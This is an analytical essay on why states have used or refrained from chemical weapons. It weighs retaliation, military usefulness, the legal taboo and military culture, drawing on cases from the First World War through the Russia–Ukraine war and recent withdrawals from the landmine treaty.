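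Russia denies using banned chemicals and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, calls the figure of 14,000 cases "mythical" in a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО* (2026). Aleshin's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (2026) reports Tarabrin's claim that Ukrainian troops fired chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Tarabrin also accused Ukraine of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and industrial acids. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that its forces do not use tear gas of any kind. The counter-accusations come from Russian officials and state media and have much less public evidence behind them than the Illinka case.

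### Why tear gas and not nerve agents

A reader raised Ukraine as an objection in the comments under Devereaux's essay, asking why, if gas suits static wars, neither army had used it there once the war had become static. The reader suggested that both sides have important allies who would be appalled.

The reply posted beneath, which follows the essay's reasoning, was that a front line can stand still even when both armies fight by the modern system, and that chemical weapons would change little because soldiers still depend on cover, concealment and firepower. This argument has considerable merit, since small drones can drop explosives into a trench with great accuracy and so give each army a cheap alternative to gas. Another reader, a former specialist in chemical defence, pointed out that minefields are better than gas at slowing an enemy and closing off ground, and both sides have laid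 mines on a huge scale.

But the reply depends on calling the Russian army a modern-system force, which is doubtful. A third reader thought Russia was failing in Ukraine because it trained its men badly and did not trust its junior officers. If so, Russia resembles a static-system army in important respects, and on Devereaux's argument we would expect it to use more gas. Calling an army modern because it has not used gas would be circular. The label has to be based on how the army trains and fights, and on that evidence Russia looks mixed.

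The tear gas also poses a problem for the reply, though it does not contradict Devereaux outright, because he deliberately left non-lethal agents out of his essay. If Russian troops have used tear gas thousands of times, they presumably find that it adds something to explosives. It may well do so against men in dugouts, for the same reason that gas can do better than explosives against foxholes. An irritant is also more practical than a nerve agent for this purpose, because a soldier can carry it in a grenade and its effect fades soon enough for the attackers to move in. To kill men with masks, an army would need far more of a lethal agent and would endanger its own infantry.

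Norms and allies explain other parts of the pattern better. Police forces around the world use tear gas, so a government can expect a milder reaction to it than to sarin. The reaction so far has been limited. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. A massacre with nerve agent would put much more pressure on the governments that still trade with Russia. Russia's denial that it has used banned chemicals also suggests that it thinks an admission would do it some harm, though governments often deny accusations.

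Ukraine's behaviour is perhaps the best evidence for the importance of allies. Its troops also have to clear trenches and dugouts, and they have drones that could carry the same grenades, so if tear gas is useful to Russia there, it should be useful to Ukraine too. But Ukraine depends on weapons and money from governments that strongly support the CWC, so it has far more to lose than Russia by breaking it. If its denial is true, the two armies responded differently to a similar military choice for political reasons.

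The military case for using nerve agents in Ukraine was weak, and using them would have damaged Russia politically. Either reason could explain its restraint, so the war cannot show which mattered more. Russia may not have had a real choice in any case. It declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017, and Devereaux argues that even a hidden reserve would be too small for sustained battlefield use. Russia would have had to rebuild its arsenal before waging large-scale chemical war, whereas it already had tear gas grenades.

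## Strategic position: retaliation, weak opponents and nuclear substitutes

An army considering gas also has to consider how the enemy would respond. Ethiopia had no gas with which to retaliate against Italy in 1935. Britain and Germany both had stockpiles in the Second World War, and the usual explanation for why neither gassed the other is that each feared retaliation in kind. The evidence for that explanation is good in some cases and surprisingly thin in others.

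### What retaliation in kind requires

The threat of retaliation requires a stockpile, aircraft or guns that can deliver it, and an enemy who believes the state has both. The enemy's belief matters most, because an arsenal it doesn't know about can't deter it, and one it wrongly believes exists can deter it as well as a real one.

After the Soviet government told London that it feared a German gas attack, Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, promised to retaliate if one took place. In a broadcast on 10 May 1942, quoted in von Hippel (2022), he said that Britain would not use gas first, but would treat gas used on the Russians exactly as if it had been used on Britain. He added that Britain had prepared "on a formidable scale" and would use its growing air superiority to carry gas to military targets all over Germany. In April 1943, after a rumour from Spain that the Germans were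 planning to use gas on the Soviet front, Churchill offered Stalin a repeat of the promise, according to a telegram in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

The British Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records a request to the Air Ministry that October for plans for "instant retaliation". Shortly before the Normandy landings of 1944, Churchill suggested cutting the workforce that made gas. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised waiting until after the landings, and he agreed.

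Keeping gas close enough to the front for quick retaliation was dangerous in itself. On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari, where the American ship *John Harvey* was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The ship exploded, and the mustard agent mixed with burning oil on the water. Von Hippel reports at least 617 injured servicemen, 83 of whom died, and an unknown number of civilian casualties. Secrecy made the harm worse because doctors did not at first know what they were treating. When the news leaked, the Allies announced that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

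Whether a threat of retaliation works also depends on how much the attacker hopes to gain. If retaliation would hurt an army five times as much as its own gas attack would help it, the army can expect to lose more than it gains whenever the chance of retaliation is above one in five. Even a doubtful threat could therefore deter the use of a weapon that offers only a modest advantage.

### Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China

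Italy, which gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, did not use gas against Britain or any other European power a few years later. The Carnegie Council cites Soviet estimates that gas caused 15,000 of the 50,000 Ethiopian casualties. That is 30%, ten times the share that Meselson gives for the Western Front. The estimates are only a rough guide, because the numbers are suspiciously round and the Soviet government had political reasons to think the worst of Mussolini. But a high share is plausible for people who had no protection.

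Japan offers a closer comparison, because the same army changed its rules within a year. According to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, the army began making gas secretly in 1929, on an island in Hiroshima prefecture, and used it extensively in China. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), from the history blog Far Outliers, reports that Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander in southern China use gas, and that the army's chief of staff explicitly forbade its use in July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into the south of French Indochina.

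According to Far Outliers, the high command presumably did not want to gas Western nations that could respond in kind. Far Outliers also attributes Japan's restraint until the end of the war to fear of American gas stocks. That motive for the 1941 order is inferred, and the order gave up little, since Japan entered southern Indochina by agreement with the French authorities and expected little fighting. Restraint against the United States is better evidence of deterrence, because it lasted through years of desperate combat.

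Treaty law does not explain the behaviour of Italy or Japan. Italy used gas despite having ratified the Geneva Protocol. Japan and the United States had not ratified it, so it did not oblige them to refrain from using gas against each other.

Fear of retaliation is harder to separate from Meselson's point about protection. A country that can make gas can usually make masks too, so Western armies were both more dangerous to attack with gas and harder to hurt with it. Racism may also have made Italian and Japanese commanders readier to gas Ethiopians and Chinese. Fear of retaliation is still probably the best single explanation for why Japan did not use gas against the Americans. Its army had the gas, experience with it and no evident scruple about using it, and the main obstacle was that the Americans could retaliate.

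### Germany's nerve agents

In 1942 a German factory began making tabun, the first nerve agent, which no other country had. The German air force held half a million gas bombs of various kinds. Three of the most powerful Nazis urged Hitler to use the nerve agents: his secretary Martin Bormann, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the labour leader Robert Ley.

In May 1943 Otto Ambros, a senior chemist at I. G. Farben, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Hitler to discuss using gas against the advancing Soviet army. Ambros argued against it. In von Hippel's account, he warned that the Allies could make more gas than Germany. Hitler accepted that this might be true of the older gases, but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros answered that the Allies also knew about tabun and could make more of it than Germany.

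Ambros was wrong, as the Allies had no nerve agents. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros may have drawn the wrong conclusion when American scientific journals stopped publishing work that seemed related to them. The censors were protecting research on the insecticide DDT, which the Germans already knew about.

This story needs some caution because von Hippel takes much of the exchange from the records of Ambros's later trial at Nuremberg. As a defendant, Ambros had an obvious interest in appearing to have talked Hitler out of using nerve gas. But Tucker reports that German intelligence made the same mistake, so the belief is better established than Ambros's part in spreading it.

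Germany might have refrained from using chemical weapons even without this mistake. The Allies had large stocks of mustard agent and phosgene, and enough bombers to drop them on German cities. Von Hippel thinks the certainty of retaliation was perhaps the most important restraint, but he lists several others. Mustard agent had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918, Allied bombing was straining German factories and supply lines, and German experts shared Ochsner's doubts about gas-filled missiles.

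### Britain in 1940 and 1944

At the start of the war, Britain's policy was to use gas only in retaliation, in line with its promise at Geneva. The Scottish newspaper The Herald quotes a meeting of army and air staffs in April 1940 that foresaw a possible change to this policy "when the gloves are really off".

Sir John Dill, the head of the army, was the strongest advocate of first use. He wrote that Britain, with its existence at stake and facing an enemy that recognised no rules, should not hesitate to adopt whatever means offered the best chance of success. Churchill agreed, and wrote that "those concerned should be beaten up" when he discovered how small the stockpile was.

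One argument against using gas was the Geneva promise, and others were practical. Devereaux writes on ACOUP that the British feared escalation to some degree and thought that using gas would lose them valuable support in occupied France. The Germans never landed, so nobody had to make the final choice. The episode is evidence about intentions only, but it suggests that neither the treaty nor the fear of German gas would necessarily have stopped a British government facing invasion from using its own.

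The roles changed in 1944, when Churchill wanted to use gas and the military leadership opposed it. German V-1 flying bombs were hitting London, and the government expected the larger V-2 rockets to follow. On 6 July Churchill asked the Chiefs of Staff to study a gas attack on Germany. He thought such an attack could stop all work at the launching sites and leave most people in the cities of the Ruhr needing constant medical care. He dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion, arguing that everyone had used gas in the previous war.

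According to *Churchill and Gas* (Lewis, 2013), Churchill believed the Germans had held back from using gas only because they feared retaliation, and he concluded, "What is to their detriment is to our advantage." Fear of retaliation restrains both sides only while each has a lot to lose. Churchill thought the balance had shifted so far that this fear now restrained only Germany.

The planners reported on 26 July that starting a gas war would do Britain more harm than good. They did expect an initial tactical advantage, according to a 1974 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, based on newly released cabinet documents. Churchill grudgingly gave way three days later, writing that he was "not at all convinced" but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

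Historians and journalists still argue over that sentence. Lewis, a British MP who has written a book on wartime planning, was answering a columnist who credited a taboo with keeping gas off the battlefield. He argued that the military and the prospect of retaliation had prevented its use, and that the clergy had nothing to do with it. He pointed out that the planners' report left morality out entirely.

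But Churchill had told the report's writers to leave morality out. He had asked for a study "in cold blood by sensible people" and not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so the lack of moral argument in the report is weak evidence of what its writers felt. Churchill also named the parsons as one of the two groups he could not defeat, which suggests that he saw moral opposition as a real political obstacle. Lewis's claim that the military advice decided the matter is better supported. But advice that gas would do more harm than good could reflect the limited usefulness of gas as well as fear of German retaliation.

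### The Soviet Union in 1941

By late 1941 German troops were close to Moscow, and the Soviet Union still did not use gas. Devereaux finds it hard to imagine that moral scruples or fear of escalation held Stalin back, so he concludes that gas must have offered no real advantage. He names no Soviet official who argued for or against using it, so his conclusion is an inference from Stalin's character and what happened.

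Devereaux is too quick to rule out fear of retaliation as a restraint on Stalin. The Soviet army spent much of 1941 retreating, which is when mustard agent is most useful, as the Germans had shown in 1918. By the spring of 1942, the Soviet government was worried enough about German gas to raise the matter with London. A ruler who expects to come off worse in a gas war has good reason not to start one, however ruthless he is. This doesn't prove that fear restrained Stalin, since an army in chaos may have been unable to organise a gas campaign.

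### Deterrence in a war for survival

Devereaux objects more broadly to the retaliation explanation, arguing that fear of escalation would not have stopped any government that thought gas would win the Second World War. The main powers were fighting for their existence and had already escalated about as far as they could. The first terror bombing came on the first day of the war, and German death squads entered Poland with the invading army.

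He is probably right about a weapon that could win the war, but the objection is weaker for a moderately effective one. Desperation makes a government more willing to take risks, but starting a gas war against an enemy with more gas and more bombers is still not sensible. Germany was desperate by 1944, but its cities were far more exposed to Allied gas than Allied cities were to German gas.

Devereaux's doubt is most convincing for the last months of the Nazi regime. By then Hitler cared little about the German population, so the threat of gas attacks on it should have deterred him much less. Bombing had also damaged the factories and transport needed for a gas campaign, so it is difficult to tell how much of the remaining restraint was by choice.

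Fear of retaliation is an even weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas against Japan. Late in the war Japan had almost no means of gassing American cities, though it could have gassed American troops or Chinese civilians. The United States also had no treaty obligation to refrain from using gas. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, with help from the chemical profession, veterans' groups and friends in Congress, had stopped the Senate from ratifying the Geneva Protocol.

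*United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues that American policy was more complicated than the automatic retaliation usually described, and that it reflected the alliance the United States was fighting in. Allies' vulnerability is therefore part of a country's strategic position, and it helps explain some of the American restraint. If the United States had started a gas war in the Pacific, Germany might have used it as a reason to gas London.

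No single cause probably explains all these decisions. Brown (1968), in *Chemical Warfare*, an early study of American policy, looked for political, economic, psychological and military restraints. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on the culture of each army. The wartime records support a mixed view, because fear of retaliation appears often in the arguments, but usually beside a low opinion of what gas would achieve.

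### Cold War stockpiles

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tons of nerve agents, but neither settled on a convincing use for them against the other. The two countries accounted for most of the 71,194 tonnes of chemical agents that governments had declared for destruction by 2009.

Devereaux describes the American chemical stockpile as mainly a small step in nuclear escalation, which a president could take to answer an attack without going straight to nuclear weapons. Devereaux doubts that anyone could have used gas this way without setting off a wider escalation. Meanwhile, researchers kept looking for a battlefield role for weapons the army already owned.

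Soviet plans are less clear. The Carnegie Council says Soviet plans in the 1960s for invading Europe involved extensive use of nerve gas, partly because it would leave important infrastructure standing. In Devereaux's account, gas was a stopgap for targets the army could not hit because it had run out of tactical nuclear weapons. Devereaux says he does not read Russian. He also notes that American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions, and that the CIA and army intelligence had lowered their expectations of chemical use by the 1980s.

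In 1969 President Richard Nixon declared that the United States would never be the first to use chemical weapons, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation. The Allies had said much the same after Bari. The United States stopped making chemical weapons for a time, then produced a new type of sarin shell from 1987 to 1990, as Tucker records. Devereaux thinks Nixon's declaration decisively ended the American ambivalence, but this overstates the change.

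Nixon went much further with biological weapons, giving them up altogether in the same year. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral thesis on the spread of chemical and biological weapons, explains that officials decided nuclear weapons were enough both for strategic deterrence and for deterring a biological attack. Public opinion and the prospect of an international ban also influenced the decision. The same logic could apply to gas, and a nuclear threat is one proposed explanation for Iraq's restraint in 1991.

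But nuclear weapons replaced gas only partly and slowly. Britain is the best example of replacement, having given up its chemical weapons by 1957, a few years after its first nuclear test, when its defence priorities and budgets were changing. France kept its chemical weapons until 1988, almost three decades after its first nuclear test, and the United States kept its own for half a century after Hiroshima. The French and American governments evidently thought gas did something nuclear weapons did not, even if that was only to let them retaliate in kind.

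### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

A state without nuclear weapons might use chemical weapons as a substitute for them. People have called chemical and biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb" since the late 1940s, and American officials often used the phrase in the 1980s. Tucker applies it to Syria, whose missiles could have carried nerve agent to Israeli cities and so partly offset Israel's nuclear force. In 1991 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, predicted that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000.

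If gas is a "poor man's atomic bomb", states that want nuclear weapons but lack them should be more likely to seek gas, and states that get nuclear weapons should lose interest in it. Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, and Neil Narang tested this statistically in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014). They compiled a list of every state they believed had sought or held chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 2000.

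Their model estimates the risk, in each year, that a country that has not already started a weapons programme will do so. The effect of each other condition is given as a ratio that multiplies this risk. If the usual risk of starting a chemical programme were 1% a year, for example, a ratio of 8 would raise it to about 8%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged. Fuller versions also account for wealth, land borders, nuclear-armed allies, treaty membership and domestic unrest.

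Horowitz and Narang found that states seeking nuclear weapons were much more likely to start seeking chemical weapons, and vice versa. But once a state had nuclear weapons, its estimated risk of starting a chemical programme fell almost to zero. They took this as support for the popular description of chemical weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

Poor Toulabi rechecked their sources and concluded that the list was badly inflated. It counted Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although according to one of its sources the Afghan government was highly unlikely to have any such capability. Many entries came from vague accusations by American officials that later authors had repeated until they looked like facts. Poor Toulabi built a new list for 1946 to 2010 and ran the same model on the years up to 2000.

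| | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| States that sought chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| States that held them | 31 | 18 |
| Risk of starting a chemical programme while seeking nuclear weapons | 8.0 times as high | 3.1 times as high, not statistically significant |
| Risk of starting one while holding nuclear weapons | almost zero | 2.4 times as high, not statistically significant |

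The near-zero result was flawed because every state that acquired nuclear weapons in Horowitz and Narang's data already had chemical weapons. These states could not start a chemical weapons programme afterwards, so the model could not test whether nuclear weapons reduced their interest in one. Poor Toulabi also found that the data file behind the published results left out some of the programmes that Horowitz and Narang listed in their article.

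Poor Toulabi's results have limits too. He had to decide many cases on incomplete evidence, and he used Horowitz and Narang's coding for a few countries he could not settle. Very few states have sought both kinds of weapon at once, so the estimates are imprecise. He calls his tests strong evidence against the "poor man's atomic bomb", but they mainly remove the evidence for it, because failing to find a statistically significant connection is weaker than showing that there is none.

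The evidence gives less support to the "poor man" half of the phrase. Wealth did not substantially affect whether a state sought chemical weapons in either version of the analysis, and many rich industrial countries had them. Cheney's forecast was also wrong. By Poor Toulabi's count, about fifteen states held chemical weapons at some point in the 1980s, somewhat fewer than Tucker's "nearly twenty", and no new state has sought or acquired them since.

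Some governments may still have thought of gas as a substitute for nuclear weapons. Syria is a plausible case, and Iraqi officials described their biological programme as a stopgap while they worked on a nuclear weapon. But most chemical programmes were small and had narrower aims, such as assassination, fighting rebels or deterring a neighbour from using gas. The statistical model covers only the start of programmes, so it leaves out nuclear powers that later scrapped their gas, as Britain did, and the reasons states that have gas decide to use it.

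## Norms, law and military culture

Fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint towards an enemy that has no gas. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald (1996) list several wars, including Korea, Vietnam and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, in which lethal gas was not used even though they see no threat of retaliation with gas. They also ask why governments that were burning down each other's cities would have feared gas more than fire.

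States may have refrained from using gas partly because "no gas" is a simple rule. It is easy to understand and a breach is hard to hide, whereas a limit on bombing leads to disputes over what counts as a military target. But the rule is simple only because people already thought of gas as a separate kind of weapon. Price attributes this view to the chemical weapons taboo, the widely shared belief that using these weapons is illegitimate whatever their military value.

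### Price's genealogy

Price calls his method a genealogy, a term he takes from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogist traces a moral rule back through the accidents and power struggles that produced it, without assuming that it arose for the reasons people now give. Price therefore studies what diplomats, soldiers and lobbyists said about gas, and how their arguments limited what later governments could say and do. He leaves aside whether gas is crueller than shrapnel.

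Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, considers an instinctive horror of poison too simple an explanation for the taboo on chemical weapons, because people who had lived through gas attacks disagreed about how horrific gas was. Wilfred Owen wrote a famous poem about the horror of gas, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* are more horrified by tanks. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas one of the most humane weapons of the war.

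Price's account begins in 1899, when Russia convened a peace conference at The Hague. According to the e-learning unit *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, Russia was still an agrarian society and feared how industry would change armaments. The conference failed to limit arms in general, but it produced a declaration whose parties promised not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases.

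No army had a gas shell when the ban passed, and Price thinks it passed because the delegates believed they were giving up nothing. In *The Thin Red Line*, an interview for the American history programme BackStory, he calls the ban "almost a throwaway". People condemned gas before armies started using it, whereas they usually condemned other new weapons, including the crossbow, the first firearms and the submarine, only after those were in use.

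The United States refused to sign. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) quotes a member of the American commission who noticed that other delegates tended to "attach odium" to the American position. Price takes this as an early, tentative sign of a norm.

The same conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but this did not prevent the later bombing of cities. An early ban is therefore not enough to create a taboo. The balloon ban may have had little lasting effect because it ran for only five years, but aircraft also proved far more useful than gas.

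### How the ban survived the First World War

Germany released its first chlorine from cylinders, which the Hague Declaration did not cover because it applied only to projectiles. The German government also defended gas openly, arguing that it was no more cruel than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

Price finds that the declaration still had some influence. France at first forbade its gunners to fire phosgene shells, and lifted the order only in February 1916, when the situation at Verdun looked critical. After the war, the director of the French chemical services said that France had been waiting for Germany to break the letter of the declaration. Price warns readers to treat such postwar accounts with caution. Even if this account is true, the declaration delayed one kind of shell by less than a year, and by 1918 every major army was firing gas freely.

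The ban on gas could easily have lapsed after the First World War, but the victors wrote a prohibition into the Treaty of Versailles, which they imposed on Germany, and cited the earlier law as its basis. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and prohibit its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, ignored this advice and proposed a complete ban on first use.

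According to Price and Tannenwald, Hughes would have settled for less if the other delegations had resisted strongly. They did not, because they thought the ban only repeated existing law and because it still let states prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol three years later. Each ban built on an earlier one, and the first had required no state to give anything up.

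After the First World War, people feared gas far more than its performance in the war justified, and its promoters had caused much of that fear. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger to win tariffs against foreign competition, and the military gas departments did so to avoid being closed in peacetime. In 1921 the *New York Times*, drawing on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline claiming that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched.

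The campaign backfired by convincing the public that gas was too terrible to allow. By late 1926, when the Senate was considering the Geneva Protocol, members of the Chemical Warfare Service were playing down the weapon they had advertised. The president of the American Chemical Society blamed the widespread feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

Price thinks people kept fearing gas partly because so few civilians had ever been exposed to it. As bombing became familiar, people came to accept it as a normal part of war. Gas remained unfamiliar, so each new use has caused the kind of shock that usually only a new weapon causes.

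The restraint of the Second World War later became an argument against chemical weapons. At a Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be especially bad because even Hitler had not used them on the battlefield. Nobody in the room knew why he had held back. If the reason was fear or bad logistics, as the wartime evidence partly suggests, then his decision strengthened the moral rule against chemical weapons even though it had little to do with morality.

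A 2018 article in The Conversation dates the taboo later than Price does, tracing the special stigma to the horrors of the First World War and to the label "weapons of mass destruction", which has covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons since 1946. This is probably a better explanation than the Hague Declaration for why ordinary people cared. But artillery killed many more soldiers in the same trenches and nobody banned it, so horror alone does not explain why gas was treated differently.

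### "Civilised" states and weak ones

The Hague Declaration applied only to wars between its parties and lapsed if a state outside it joined the fighting. Signing such agreements was one way for a country to show that it belonged among the "civilised" nations. Price argues that this made it harder for European powers to gas one another but easier to gas everyone else. Italy drew the same distinction about its war in Ethiopia, claiming that the Ethiopians had shown themselves unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation.

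Ethiopia is weak evidence for this part of the argument, because the Ethiopians also had no masks and no gas to retaliate with, so any of the main explanations would have predicted that Italy would gas them. British diplomacy is a better test, since Britain was only a bystander. In 1936 a mere suggestion that the sides in the Spanish Civil War might use gas led Britain to send diplomats to investigate and to warn of grave consequences. By Price's account, however, reports of Japanese gas attacks on the Chinese were ignored. British governments had strategic reasons to care more about Spain, but the contrast suggests that they applied different standards to different victims.

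The reputation of gas also changed. Around 1900 people feared it as a future weapon of the great industrial powers, but by the 1980s they associated it with weak states. Poor Toulabi found that the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" is an unreliable guide to which countries acquired gas, but Price is interested in how the phrase affected the weapon's image. Several Arab governments took up the comparison and said they would keep their chemical weapons for as long as Israel kept its nuclear ones. They were defending their right to have the weapons, and hardly anyone defended using them. Their comparison with nuclear weapons made gas look even less like an ordinary weapon.

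This change also gave the great powers a selfish reason to support the taboo. They had nuclear weapons and excellent conventional ones, and a ban on gas deprived weaker states of a cheap deterrent. Price accepts that such power politics now helps sustain the norm, so his position is closer to Devereaux's than a reader would expect from their general arguments.

### What could have gone otherwise

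Price calls the taboo contingent because he thinks nothing about gas made it certain to arise. If some army had already owned gas shells in 1899, the delegates would probably have refused to ban them. Without the Hague Declaration, he thinks, governments would probably not have agreed on a ban between the wars. If the chemical lobby had been less vocal, gas might not have been on the agenda at all, and a few determined opponents in Washington could have persuaded Hughes to settle for a ban on gassing civilians.

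States could have broken the rule against using gas at several points in the Second World War. Price wonders what Britain would have done if the Germans had landed. He also wonders whether Harry Truman, who seemed not to share Franklin Roosevelt's personal dislike of gas, would have used it if the fighting in the Pacific islands had gone on for another year or two.

How much each of these events mattered is a matter of judgement. The argument about 1899 is persuasive because later negotiators relied on the earlier text. The claim that the chemical lobby was indispensable is weaker, since the war had caused more than a million gas casualties and some politicians would surely have proposed a ban anyway. Price shows that particular people's choices shaped the taboo, but not that it was strong enough to stop a government that badly wanted to use gas.

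### Legro's military cultures

Legro (1995) argues in *Cooperation under Fire* that restraint originates inside the armed forces. In his account, every service has a dominant idea of how to win wars, and it trains, spends and plans accordingly. Weapons that fit the idea get money and talented officers, and they come to look effective. Other weapons are neglected, and in a crisis nobody senior presses the government to use them.

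Legro tests this idea on the war between Britain and Germany, using documents from Germany, Britain, the United States and the former Soviet Union. Before 1939 governments had condemned the use of gas, the bombing of civilians and the sinking of merchant ships without warning as inhumane, but only the restraint on gas lasted.

| | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Bombing of cities | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
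| Law in 1939 | Detailed rules that both countries had accepted | No treaty on air bombing in force | Geneva Protocol |
| British habits | A navy built around battleships | An air force built around long-range bombing | An army with little interest in gas |
| German habits | A submarine force trained to attack trade | An air force designed mainly to support the army | An army that relied on fast offensives |
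| Who escalated first | Germany, in 1939 | Britain, in May 1940 | Neither |

The German submarine service had prepared to attack merchant shipping and pressed for permission to do so without restrictions. Its crews were sinking ships without warning before the end of 1939. British admirals saw the submarine as support for the battle fleet and kept their restrictions until the spring of 1940, even though Germany depended on iron ore shipped by sea.

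In the air war between Britain and Germany, Britain was the first to attack the other's homeland, though Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam. The Royal Air Force had based its case for independence on the claim that bombers could win wars. It began regular raids on German industry in May 1940, months before the Blitz, although it was smaller than the Luftwaffe.

The submarine rules were more detailed than the ban on gas, so if law had been decisive, they should have lasted at least as long. The United States had ratified the submarine rules but not the Geneva Protocol, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor and never used gas in the war. A simple calculation of advantage also explains the record poorly, because Britain had fewer bombers than Germany and a crowded capital within German range, which gave it every reason to avoid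 bombing.

Gas also poses a difficulty for Legro's account. The German army may have neglected it because, as Devereaux argues, contaminated ground hinders a fast offensive. In that case, what Legro calls "culture" is just sound military judgement. His best answer is the case of British submarines, where a service apparently passed up an opportunity that it undervalued out of habit, but there is no equally clear example for gas.

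Price raises a different objection, though he notes that Legro does not dismiss the ban altogether. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were badly prepared for gas because legal and moral opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon like the machine gun. On this view, Price and Legro describe two stages of the same process, in which the ban discouraged armies from investing in gas, and armies that had not invested in it saw no reason to use it.

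### Do states ban only useless weapons?

Devereaux argues on ACOUP that great powers ban a weapon only once they no longer need it, and may then enforce the ban on smaller states. M. W. Royse made a similar argument in a 1928 book on aerial bombing, writing that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely the rules of war are to restrict it.

Devereaux's main evidence is a comparison between weapons. The United States and Russia refused to join the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they keep large nuclear arsenals. Both agreed to destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, even though rebuilding such an arsenal during a war would take a long time. Devereaux concludes that they expect to need mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons again, but not gas. The comparison is a good one because it holds the governments constant and changes only the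 weapon. But the weapons differ in reputation as well as usefulness, and gas had been legally banned for about seventy years before anyone started negotiating the landmine treaty.

Price offers a counterexample from the 1920s. The United States pushed for a ban on gas at Washington and again at Geneva, while recognising that it would "give up a material advantage" if gas warfare disappeared. This shows that at least one great power was willing to ban a weapon it thought useful. The sacrifice was limited, though, because the proposed ban let every country keep its stocks and the Senate then declined to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

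### Landmines and cluster munitions

In 2020, Devereaux predicted that bans on effective weapons would probably never succeed, and much of what has happened since supports him. He said countries found it easy to sign such bans if they did not expect to fight a conventional war or could count on an ally to use the banned weapons for them.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, in December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while it fights, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

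In March 2025, Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That treaty has held up better so far, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports 124 member countries.

These withdrawals show that a government may abandon a norm when it thinks it will soon have to fight, and that states had banned a weapon they might need. Finland joined the Ottawa Treaty in 2012, eleven years before it joined NATO, so it gave up mines when it had a long border with Russia and no formal ally to lay them for it. Devereaux's theory explains the reversal well but does not easily explain that original decision.

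The treaty has also had effects beyond the countries now leaving it. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and for years even the main powers outside the treaty largely avoided using them. The treaty still has 162 members. Many of them have no war in prospect, so membership has required little sacrifice, but the number of mines destroyed suggests that it was more than a gesture.

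No country had left the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) by December 2025, and the four UN members outside it had never joined. The five countries that withdrew from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, have stayed in the CWC. They could have left it with 90 days' notice, half of what the Ottawa Treaty requires. Russia has also stayed, and it denies accusations of chemical attacks.

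Both theories predict this. Mines are cheap and help a small army hold a border, while gas would do little for Finland or Poland that mines and artillery could not do better. Any European government that proposed to rearm with nerve agent would also face a far worse reaction at home and among its allies than it did over mines. Planning papers could help show which consideration matters more. Evidence that defence staffs studied gas and rejected it as ineffective would favour Devereaux. Price would have the better case if nobody thought of studying it, although planners also ignore weapons they already believe are useless.

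### How uselessness and morality work together

One reader of Devereaux's essay replied that a ban may need both low military value and moral objection. The reader pointed out that no government would bother to sign a treaty against using toy guns in battle, though no army would miss them. Similarly, the bomber zeppelin, Devereaux's own comparison, disappeared without a campaign against it. A weapon's uselessness can explain why armies drop it, but not why governments spend decades negotiating a treaty and send inspectors to enforce it.

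Devereaux's own account includes moral objections indirectly. He lists lost diplomatic support among the drawbacks of gas, along with the damage to morale when soldiers do not want to see themselves as delivering an inhumane weapon. Both effects exist only because many people think gas is wrong. A general who avoids gas purely to keep an ally is still responding to the taboo, because the ally objects to gas on moral grounds.

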